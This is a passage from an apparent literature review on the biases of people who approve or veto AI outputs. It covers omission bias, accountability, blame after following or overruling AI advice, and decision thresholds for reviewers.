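*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) is the standard demonstration of omission bias in moral judgement. In one of its stories, John, an amateur tennis player, knows that a salad dressing will make his opponent, Ivan, ill. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others he deliberately says nothing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 57 students, 65% rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. The results were similar for a story about a witness who protects a guilty driver by either lying or keeping quiet.

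The students had compared all the endings side by side, and critics doubted that the effect would survive if each person saw only one. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested this with 313 American participants, who each read one ending of each story. Those who read about a harmful act rated it 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations more immoral than others rated the matching omission. They also thought the act was more intentional, which could explain some of the difference.

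The result for regret was the opposite, as participants thought John would regret his silence slightly more than he would regret recommending the dressing. Jamison and colleagues suggest that people may see someone who actively does wrong as less capable of remorse, or may have thought John would regret not doing more to win. These stories involve people who want to cause harm, so they provide little evidence about how a well-meaning reviewer would feel after a mistake.

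Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average effect of *g* = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Here *g* is the difference between two average ratings, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act is harsher than a randomly chosen rating of a harmful omission about 62% of the time. The ends of the interval correspond to about 54% and 71%. They found some signs that positive results were more likely to be published, but the effect survived most corrections for this.

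The results behind this average vary widely between studies. An earlier version of the analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, estimated the effect at 0.80 and attributed about 94% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance. It also found signs of a larger effect when the same people judged both the act and the omission, as they did in the original tennis experiment.

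The published analysis's most important finding for reviewers, whose vetoes are decisions, is that the effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Even the overall average could be as low as 0.14, so the effect on decisions might be quite small. In another experiment, Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate two ways of dealing with an infection. Doing nothing carried a 20% chance of brain damage, and treatment carried a 15% chance. People preferred doing nothing in 13% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the risks, people preferred treatment, which was now more dangerous, in 2%. This is evidence of a bias, but most people chose the safer option in both versions, whereas about two-thirds had judged John's silence more leniently than his recommendation.

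Omission bias may therefore affect reviewers mainly through how they think others will judge them. A reviewer may be willing to approve an output on its merits but expect colleagues to judge a harmful approval more harshly than a harmful veto. The experiments on moral judgement give that expectation some support.

The experiments on the status quo have mostly held up too. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four scenarios from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 study, using two samples of just over 300 Americans. In the scenarios about a budget, an investment and a job, people chose an option more often when it was described as the existing one. The scenario about a car's colour showed no substantial effect.

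Xiao and colleagues also cite choices people made outside the laboratory. When drivers in Pennsylvania could pay less for car insurance by giving up part of their right to sue, 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, where drivers started with the limited right and could pay more for the full one, only 20% bought it.

These results are weaker evidence for loss aversion. Loss aversion would explain them, because giving up an existing option means losing some things to gain others. But people might also stay with what they have because switching takes effort, because they know less about the alternative, or because they want to be consistent. Samuelson and Zeckhauser still found the bias in scenarios where switching took no effort, which leaves several of the other explanations. A preference for an existing job or investment also doesn't show whether a person weighs a loss twice as heavily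 as an equal gain or only slightly more.

Ritov and Baron's 1992 experiments give a further reason for doubt. Students adjusted two options until they found them equally attractive, and whether one option was already in force made no clear difference. Loss aversion relative to the current situation should have made the existing option more valuable. Ritov and Baron suggest that loss aversion might be limited to losses that people cause by acting, though they acknowledge that people's dislike of fair gambles is an obvious exception. If they are right, loss aversion and omission bias are partly the same effect, and it would be a mistake to add them together when predicting a reviewer's threshold.

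### Whether the preference for inaction is a mistake

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argue that the vaccine experiments never established a general reluctance to vaccinate. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults to choose when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. In both groups, a clear majority chose to vaccinate. Few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. The regret they expected to feel if either choice turned out badly was a better predictor, and it led some people to vaccinate and others to refuse.

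Connolly and Reb also blame the way earlier researchers measured the bias. Naming the exact death rate at which one would stop vaccinating is much harder than saying yes or no. Ritov and Baron's results varied widely with the method. When people named the highest vaccine risk they would accept, their average limit was about half the risk of the disease. In another experiment, 40 people wrote down how deadly a flu would have to be before they would accept a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000. The average answer was about 2,600 in 100,000, or roughly 260 times the risk of the vaccine. A few very large answers can dominate an average like that, and treating either ratio as a fixed property of people would be unwise.

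In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) reply with new data, collected by methods they consider appropriate, in which omission bias still appears. They find a small preference for whatever is normal, but it cannot explain the preference for inaction. They accept that people differ a great deal and that some are biased towards action instead. They consider omission bias a concern even if only a substantial minority has it.

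In one of the 1994 experiments, 34% of participants said they would probably refuse a vaccine half as deadly as the flu. If a company's reviewers resembled these participants, about a third would be far too cautious, while the rest would show no excess caution. If only one person reviewed each output, the decision would then depend on who reviewed it.

Another objection is that people who favour inaction may be following a moral rule they would defend after careful thought. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, even when killing would save more lives. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* maintains that judgements based on such rules are no less rational than judgements based on consequences, and that psychologists should not decide which morality is better. The standard dilemmas are also hard to interpret. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin,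 2020) describes them as dilemmas in which the option with the better consequences requires an action, while following the moral rule requires none. A person who does nothing might therefore be obeying the rule or might just be reluctant to act.

Spranca and colleagues answer with the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that the features that separate acts from omissions, such as how many different movements would have led to the same result, have no moral importance. They add that philosophers who defend the distinction eventually rely on their intuitions about particular cases. Those intuitions are what is in dispute, and philosophers might share the bias.

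Ritov and Baron offer a more direct argument. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, and the victims will be chosen at random from the same population either way. Each person is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. This argument is persuasive for a vaccine, since the same child faces both risks, but less so if the action endangers people who would otherwise be safe and who gain nothing from it.

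The moral rule therefore gives reviewers a defence only in some cases. A reviewer might reasonably apply a stricter standard to an AI's medical advice that could injure a patient who never agreed to the risk. It is much harder to see why the rule should cover old branches on a company's server, because the company bears the loss from either error and employs the reviewer to weigh one against the other.

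### From one vaccine to hundreds of outputs

Most of the differences between deciding whether to vaccinate an imaginary child and reviewing an AI's outputs suggest that reviewers would show a weaker bias. Baron and Ritov concluded in 2004 that the bias depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts. When a reviewer approves a command, an agent carries it out and is the more direct cause of any damage, so approval might feel more like allowing harm than doing it. The bias could be stronger when the reviewer personally sends an AI's draft to a customer or runs its code.

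Reviewers are also formally responsible for the result, as are the parents in the vaccine stories, but bystanders are not. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people preferred harmful acts to harmful omissions when the decision maker was responsible for those affected. The 2022 meta-analysis found some indication that responsibility changes the size of the effect, but included too few studies to settle the matter. A reviewer whose job is to keep a project moving may see a needless veto as a failure to do that job.

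Reviewers also make more decisions than the participants in these experiments did. The students in Ritov and Baron's second 1992 experiment made 45 choices each and still favoured inaction, so the bias does not vanish after the first few decisions. But they never experienced the results of their choices. A reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs, nearly all of them harmless, may come to regard approval as the normal response, and the small preference for what is normal would then favour approval. One memorable accident could reverse this, because the reviewer would again expect to regret approving.

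The vaccine experiments also told people the risks and gave them time to think, so they show what someone might do after noticing that either choice could cause harm. A reviewer clearing a long queue may not notice the harm a veto could cause, or may not read the output closely enough to notice the harm of approving it. The experiments therefore apply best to the occasional output that makes a reviewer stop and think, such as a command to delete a live database. Some reviewers will probably veto such outputs more often than the risks justify, particularly if they will hear about any damage. For routine outputs, the experiments give little reason to expect a strong bias towards the veto, and the vaccine study's ratio of 1.8 is not a sound basis for predicting how many outputs a reviewer will block.

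## Experiments on accountability and blame

Reviewers at work usually expect that they may have to defend a decision, and that expectation can change the decision. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied this with an approve-or-veto task in which subjects judged whether a drug was acceptable for the US market.

### A drug that saves more people than it kills

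The researchers looked at the effects of the drug's expected benefits, its expected risk of side effects, whether it was already on the market, and whether the subjects felt accountable for their judgement. Accepting a drug already on the market leaves things as they are, while accepting a new one means that some people will suffer side effects they would otherwise have avoided.

Subjects were more willing to accept a drug when its benefits were greater and its risks lower. But they tolerated especially little risk when they felt accountable and were judging a new drug. Accountability widened the gap between their tolerance for a new drug's risks and their tolerance for the risks of a drug already on the market. This suggests that it did more than make them careful about side effects, since that should have counted equally against both drugs.

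Many accountable subjects also tried to avoid deciding. They were especially likely to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else when a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, even though the drug would save many more lives than it took. Yet they reasoned about the problem in a more complex way, recognising competing considerations and trying to relate them to each other.

For a reviewer, putting off a decision can have the same effect as making one. If an agent waits for permission, an unanswered prompt acts as a veto until someone answers it, and nobody has to take responsibility for refusing. If the agent goes ahead unless somebody objects, the same delay lets the output through.

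Tetlock and Boettger attribute their results to loss aversion and blame avoidance, which strengthen each other. Loss aversion makes a new drug's harms seem larger than its benefits. Blame avoidance adds a political reason for caution, because the people who lose from the change are identifiable and can hold the decision maker responsible. With the earlier costs of 1 and 4, doubling the weight on losses or adding a blame cost of 5 would roughly halve the approval threshold of 0.20, and doing both would cut it to about 0.05.

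The blame half of this explanation has better evidence, because accountability made a measurable difference. The loss-aversion half is harder to separate from omission bias. Releasing a new drug and withdrawing an old one both require someone to act, so keeping the status quo and doing nothing are the same choice here. When Ritov and Baron separated the two, inaction mattered more than keeping the status quo.

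Tetlock and Boettger also warn against calling the result a bias too quickly, since a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can be reasonable in another. If the public regards a death caused by an approved drug as worse than a death for lack of one, an official who gives the first more weight is doing what the public wants, even if more people die. Tetlock's later paper with Mellers, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), is more critical. It cites the drug study as an example of accountability's "perverse effects" and describes the resulting risk aversion as rather indiscriminate. It also cites an experiment by Curley and colleagues in which accountability made people more averse to options with unknown odds. This finding is relevant to reviewers of AI outputs, who seldom know the odds that an output will do harm.

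### When accountability improves judgement

Accountability can reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, and Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the research asked when each happens. The drug study is therefore not a reason to stop requiring people to justify their decisions. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) summarises the review's four sources of feeling accountable: people may know that someone is watching, expect others to trace the action to them, expect to give reasons, or expect consequences that depend on how well they did. A permission prompt that logs the reviewer's name relies on the second source, and a box for the reviewer's reasons relies on the third.

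Accountability improves decisions only under fairly demanding conditions, which Tetlock described in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017). People need to know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, and their audience must be one they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also be free of pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Under these conditions, they tend to look for objections to their own thinking before others can raise them. Tetlock thinks most forms of accountability do not meet these conditions and do not improve decisions.

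Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know their audience's views and have no earlier commitments would save effort by adopting a position the audience would accept. A reviewer will lean towards the veto if their manager keeps bringing up last month's outage, and towards approval if the manager only ever asks when the feature will ship. Accountability therefore doesn't in itself favour caution, and the drug study may partly reflect what subjects assumed their audience would condemn.

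Accountability affects people differently once they have committed themselves. Tetlock told Beck that when people must answer for something they can't undo, they spend most of their effort finding reasons why they were right, and their views become more rigid. An accountable reviewer who has approved nine steps of an agent's plan might therefore wrongly approve the tenth, since a veto could amount to admitting that the earlier approvals were mistakes. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of making people less attached to failing projects. Three worked best: making bad outcomes less threatening, setting a minimum target below which the policy would change, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the result.

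Accountability can also make people use too much information. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) had people make predictions from useful evidence, either alone or mixed with other details, some of them irrelevant. Irrelevant details tend to make predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect, and accountability strengthened it. This would produce extra vetoes from a reviewer with a low threshold. If the evidence supports a 1% chance of harm, but a few irrelevant facts about the task raise the estimate to 6%, a reviewer with a 5% threshold will block the output.

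Accountability sometimes has little effect. Gill and colleagues note that people who are accountable for results sometimes fail to adopt strategies that take substantial effort, perhaps because the stress uses up their attention. Holding reviewers accountable also can't give them knowledge they lack, such as how to read the programming language an agent is using.

The overall record is more favourable than Tetlock's remarks to Beck suggest. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour. In an experiment described on Accountable Governance, a research group's website, professional regulators and students had to make a judgement from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' judgement in several ways. For example, they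 recalled information more accurately and did not give too much weight to whatever they had read last.

These findings are compatible with the drug study, because accountability mainly improves the reviewer's estimate of the risk, while fear of blame lowers the level of risk at which the reviewer vetoes. A reviewer who expects to justify each decision could therefore understand the risks better and still veto more outputs than the risks warrant.

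### Accountability for process and for outcome

An organisation can hold reviewers accountable for how they decided (process accountability) or for how things turned out (outcome accountability). If a reviewer reads a command, checks the backups and approves it, but the command happens to cause damage anyway, they are safe from blame under process accountability but could easily be blamed under outcome accountability.

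Most laboratory evidence favours process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which it made people's probability estimates better calibrated, their search for information more thorough, and their attachment to failing projects weaker. One explanation is that people feel safe as long as they can defend their procedure, so stress interferes less with their thinking.

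Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. The experimenters usually did not tell subjects what counted as a good process, so subjects had to think hard about what they could defend. An employee who knows the official checklist can just follow it, even when it is bad. The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. Subjects accountable for process typically expected an interview about their reasoning, which implies some respect, whereas those accountable for outcomes sometimes got only a score or a bonus. The wording may matter too, since "we ask that you explain" is friendlier than "you will be required to explain".

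In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes or both. A US intelligence research agency sponsored the tournament. It had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date, and forecasters could revise their probabilities until each question closed.

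All three groups had the same 90 minutes of training. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations. The outcome score was the Brier score, a standard measure of error equal to the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. A forecaster who gives 75% to the correct one of two options scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

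Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The last column of the table converts each score into a probability. A forecaster who always gave that probability to the correct one of two options would earn the same score.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Same score as always giving the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
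| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

Forecasters held accountable for outcomes did better than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. However, the explanations produced under process accountability were more useful to other forecasters. A separate group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 (lower is better), but that comparison is less reliable because the groups were not well matched and this one received no training or feedback on its forecasts. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the difference, since another untrained group that was accountable for outcomes scored 0.269, but the lack of feedback may well explain it.

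The tournament is a better guide than the short laboratory studies to how people learn under accountability. Every question eventually had an answer, whatever the forecaster had said, and the Brier score penalises an overestimate of risk as severely as an equal underestimate. Reviewers, however, seldom find out whether the outputs they veto were safe, so an organisation that copied the tournament's outcome accountability would end up punishing only wrongful approvals unless it found a way to test what its reviewers had blocked.

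Tetlock and Mellers describe an excuse that a reviewer who vetoes too many AI outputs could also use. An intelligence analyst who has overestimated an enemy can claim to have made "the right mistake", because underestimating the enemy would have been far worse. That may be true, or it may be an excuse for exaggerating every threat. Process accountability gives an organisation some chance of telling which, because a supervisor can read the reasons for a veto even if nobody will ever know whether it was necessary.

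### Blame after advice from an AI

Whether reviewers have reason to fear blame depends on how other people judge them. Legal scholars and ethicists have expected that a decision maker who followed an AI's advice could shift some of the blame for a mistake to the algorithm, and that one who ignored the advice would get more blame than if there had been none.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested both expectations in survey experiments with Americans. Respondents read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge's decision is equivalent to a reviewer's wrongful approval. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer, or both. Respondents then rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

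The first study pooled two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. A judge who followed the algorithm received about 9% more blame than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected its advice to imprison the driver received about 6% more. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant, and it did not matter whether the advice came from a person or a machine. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. All the effects were small, and the researchers found no effect on people's willingness to vote for the judge.

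A second study, with 1,423 people, again found no support for the expected pattern, and the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Two results suggest possible reasons. When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least trust, a difference that the overall average partly hides. When the judge had followed the advice, some respondents seemed to think the judge had given up a duty to decide personally, although Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this explanation.

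In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) had a representative sample of 2,000 US adults act as mock jurors. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Doctors who rejected advice to give standard treatment faced a greater risk of liability than those who accepted it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, however, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not similarly reduce the risk.

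These doctors were approving or vetoing an AI's output, and the jurors did not favour those who vetoed it. A doctor who vetoes the advice still has to treat the patient, so harm after a veto is as visible as harm after an approval. In the one comparison where accepting or rejecting the advice made a clear difference, the doctor who had rejected it fared worse. Stremitzer said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that the results contradict the common view that malpractice law discourages doctors from using AI. He still advised doctors who strongly believe an AI is wrong not to follow it.

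Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a clearer penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In their hypothetical malpractice case, a radiologist misses a bleed in a patient's brain. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants sided with the patient half of the time if the AI had also missed the bleed, and notably more often if the AI had found it. In the second case, the radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had flagged, and so faced the extra penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess assumed for a wrongful approval against advice.

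The penalty depends on what jurors know about the AI's error rate and the radiologist's working methods. In the case where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when Bernstein and colleagues told them how often the AI was wrong in reporting no abnormality. In a later study of 282 mock jurors, which Penn State described in March 2026, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the images once, but only 53% faulted one who had read them twice. The harm to the patient was no smaller in the second case, so jurors seem to have given credit for the more careful process.

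### Why judges and radiologists fare differently

The results may differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Ozer and colleagues asked how much blame the judge deserved, while the radiology studies asked people to choose a side. When opinion is evenly divided, small differences in blame can change many verdicts. But the difference in questions can't fully explain the results, because respondents did not blame the judge more for rejecting the algorithm's advice than for following it. A more sensitive question would not have turned that finding into a penalty for disagreeing.

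The kind of mistake probably matters more. The bleed was already in the image when the radiologist read it, and the AI's finding is good evidence that a competent reader could have seen it. An algorithm that rates a driver as dangerous is forecasting the actions of someone who has not yet chosen to drink and drive. The forecast might have been right by luck, and a judge could have had good reasons to give the driver a chance. People may also expect a judge, but not a radiologist, to exercise personal judgement about justice.

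If this is right, a reviewer of AI outputs should expect the most blame when the advice pointed to a specific, checkable fault. A programmer is in the radiologist's position if they approve a command despite a second model's warning that it will delete the live database. Someone who approves a marketing plan that an algorithm gave a 60% risk score is in a position closer to the judge's.

None of these studies includes a reviewer whose veto only prevented something good. The judge in Ozer and colleagues' study never jails a driver who would have done no harm, and the radiologist in Bernstein's case missed a disease rather than raising a false alarm. The experiments therefore measure how advice affects blame for visible harm, and they can't show how much more blame a wrongful approval attracts than an ordinary wrongful veto.

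### Feared blame and actual blame

Reviewers choose before anyone has assigned blame, so their choices are affected by the blame they expect, and that expectation can be wrong. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who said that potential liability would make him unlikely to go against an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal. They also cite Albright's study of bail decisions, in which judges behaved as if a recommendation would protect them from blame. But a recommendation did not reduce the blame that survey respondents assigned to a hypothetical judge.

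In the drug study, too, feeling accountable was enough to change people's judgements. If reviewers respond the same way, actual blame matters only as far as it changes what they expect, and they may get little chance to learn whether their expectations are right. Someone who vetoes every doubtful output never finds out that colleagues would have forgiven a reasonable approval that went wrong, but one public reprimand can lead a whole team to expect harsh blame.

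Reviewers' fear of blame may be realistic even when it exceeds what the average survey response would justify. Reviewers answer to a particular manager, not a representative sample of Americans, and that manager might have bought the AI tool, trust it a great deal, and belong to the minority that blames people heavily for overruling it. Doctors may also reasonably worry about a lawsuit even if most jurors would take their side, since being sued is costly even for a doctor who wins. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice.

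To test directly whether reviewers expect too much blame, an experiment would need to compare the blame they expect for each error with the blame that the people judging them would assign in the same case. None of the experiments above did this. If reviewers do expect too much, telling them how their colleagues judge such cases might be enough to raise their thresholds. If their expectations are accurate, reassuring them would be misleading, and the organisation would have to change what it punishes.

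## Experiments in which people check an AI's output

In the experiments described so far, people usually knew how likely the harm was, or judged a decision somebody else had made. Someone checking an AI's output has to work out whether it is wrong. They may make mistakes because they weigh approving a bad output differently from vetoing a good one, but also because they can't tell good outputs from bad ones.

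### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each review 100 harmful outputs and 100 harmless ones.

| | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 16 | 16 |
| **Ben** | 7 | 31 |
| **Carla** | 31 | 31 |

Ben is as good as Ana at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, but vetoes at a lower level of suspicion. Carla is worse at telling them apart, so she vetoes more harmless outputs than Ana does and also approves more harmful ones. Counting only the wrongful vetoes would make Ben and Carla look equally overcautious.

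Psychologists call this ability discrimination and often measure it with

*d′* = *z*(share of harmful outputs vetoed) − *z*(share of harmless outputs vetoed).

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Ana's *d′* is 1 − (−1) = 2, Ben's is also 2, and Carla's is 1. The measure assumes that reviewers' suspicions about harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true.

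If wrongful vetoes do a lot of harm, persuading Ben to be less cautious would help. The same change would mostly lead Carla to replace wrongful vetoes with wrongful approvals, so she needs better information or more training.

### When bad cases are rare

Most reviewers see few harmful outputs, and that rarity alone can shift their threshold for a veto. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label photographs of white blood cells to train an AI model, picking out the cancerous cells, called blasts. The choice has the same form as a review, although the photographs are not AI outputs. Passing a blast as normal corresponds to a wrongful approval, and flagging a normal cell to a wrongful veto.

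The first analysis used older laboratory data from students who knew what share of the cells were blasts. When blasts were rarer, students missed a larger share of them and flagged fewer normal cells. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote among seven students missed slightly more. Voting helps only when the average voter is right more often than wrong. If three people each catch a blast 49% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority catches it about 48.5% of the time.

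Some of this shift is good reasoning. Suppose a cell has a feature that is four times as common among blasts as among normal cells. If half of all cells are blasts, the chance that this one is a blast is 80%, but if only 10% are, the chance is 31%. A labeller who considers the two errors equally bad should flag the cell when blasts are common and pass it when they are rare. But if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the labeller should flag any cell with more than a 20% chance of being a blast, which includes this one in both cases. Epping and colleagues treat the shift as a bias, and that is fair where misses are much worse than false alarms, as they often are in medicine.

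Their field experiment tried to counteract it. On DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images, 290 participants judged whether cells were blasts, as 20% of them were. A third of the images each person saw came from a separate set with known answers. Participants got feedback on these images and were ranked in the contest by their answers to them. For some participants 20% of the feedback images were blasts, and for others 50% were. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

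When few of the feedback images showed blasts, individual participants missed 35–40% of the blasts among the other images and flagged 10–15% of the normal cells. Balanced feedback lowered the miss rate and raised the false-alarm rate, making the two much more even, as a shift in the threshold for answering "blast" would. This might not mean that a bias was corrected, because a participant whose prize depends on a balanced set of images has good reason to answer "blast" more readily.

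Because the labellers gave probabilities, the researchers could also use each person's answers on the feedback images to estimate how far that person's probabilities were off, and adjust them. In the group with few blasts in the feedback, this adjustment raised the individual miss rate to about 58% and lowered the false alarm rate to about 3%. On these figures, *d′* went from roughly 1.5 to 1.7, so the labellers' discrimination barely changed while the threshold moved a long way. Misses probably rose because an accurate probability seldom reaches 50% when blasts are rare and the evidence is weak.

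The researchers then averaged nine people's adjusted probabilities for each image and corrected the average *p* with the same kind of formula:

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*.

Here *f* is the corrected probability, and *α* and *β* come from the images with known answers. As long as *α* is positive, the formula leaves the ranking of the images unchanged, so it can change a yes-or-no label only by moving the cut-off from an average of 50% to 1 / (1 + *e*^(*β*/*α*)). That was enough to reduce the misses from about 55% to about 9%, with false alarms still at about 3%. The group had therefore been able to tell the cells apart, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. In one set of labels, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

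Image-recognition models trained on the labels largely inherited their errors. For example, the group whose feedback included few blasts missed 28% of the blasts in its yes-or-no labels, and models trained on those labels missed 24% in new images. Within that group, the labels with the final correction also produced the models that missed the fewest blasts.

A company could imitate the balanced feedback by adding known bad outputs to its reviewers' queue and telling them which ones they had missed. This would probably lead to more wrongful vetoes, so it makes sense only if a wrongful approval is worse than a wrongful veto.

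### When a veto takes more work

Reviewers may also approve because a veto takes more effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker accepted or flagged ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, of which four were wrong. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure.

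Accepting a figure counts as approval, and flagging it counts as a veto. Workers who had to type in a correction flagged fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

A higher approval threshold would explain most of this. But the typing may also have improved some workers' judgement, because workers who had to find the right value might have discovered that the AI had already given it.

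The effect of effort is easy to add to the earlier formula. If every veto costs the reviewer an effort *e*, whether or not the veto is right, the approval threshold becomes

(C_V + *e*) / (C_V + C_A).

With losses of 1 and 4, an effort of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30. Fear of blame lowers it, and an effort of 1 per veto would cancel the blame penalty of 5 in the earlier example. A reviewer can therefore look well balanced because two distortions cancel out. If the company then made vetoes easier, the reviewer would become too cautious.

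Vetoing an AI's output at work can take much more effort than typing a number. Someone who rejects a coding agent's patch may have to write the code by hand, and a company adds to the effort if it requires written reasons for vetoes but not for approvals.

Workers in the experiment also made mistakes that no change in their threshold for rejecting figures could have fixed. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. In another table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this took similar knowledge, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. With a lower threshold, workers would have caught more of the accounting errors but would have been even more likely to reject the correct figure.

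Some of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more correct ones but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that it matters who reviews an AI's output. They are probably right, but this task favoured sceptics because more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. If only one figure in a hundred had been wrong, people inclined to flag figures would mostly have vetoed correct ones.

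Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers did not improve accuracy. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start were hardly more suspicious of the rest than those who saw three right ones.

### When the AI is too strict

Sometimes the AI makes the harsh judgement and a person has to correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. In the harsh version four were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version one was right, so the fair mark was 2. A label attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

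In the harsh version, teachers corrected the unfairly low mark of 5 less when they believed an AI had given it. Their final marks were an average of 1.59 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.39 points when they believed a colleague had given the 5. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%, and the researchers put it at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties.

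In the lenient version, the remaining error was 1.94 points with a colleague's label and 1.82 with an AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found that the AI label's effect differed between the two versions.

The list of right and wrong answers was the same under both labels and gave every teacher enough information to work out the fair mark. The label therefore probably affected the teachers' willingness to overrule the proposed mark, not their ability to spot the error. The teachers stayed further from the fair mark when correcting the error meant lowering a student's mark than when it meant raising it, so they were not harsh in general.

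An unfairly low mark is similar to a recommendation to veto a good output. Human review may therefore correct fewer mistakes made by an overly strict AI than by an equally strict colleague. In the same way, a safety filter that wrongly flags a harmless answer could lead a reviewer to veto it, even if the reviewer has no fear of blame.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI seem competent. Their evidence is weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and teachers rated colleagues as more able than the AI in both versions. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Each teacher marked only one piece of work and no real student's grade was at stake, so we can't tell from the experiment whether teachers would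 still defer after working for a term with a grader that kept making the same mistake.

### Experts who give the AI too little weight

Experts can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They estimated the probability of each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or a follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five senior radiologists.

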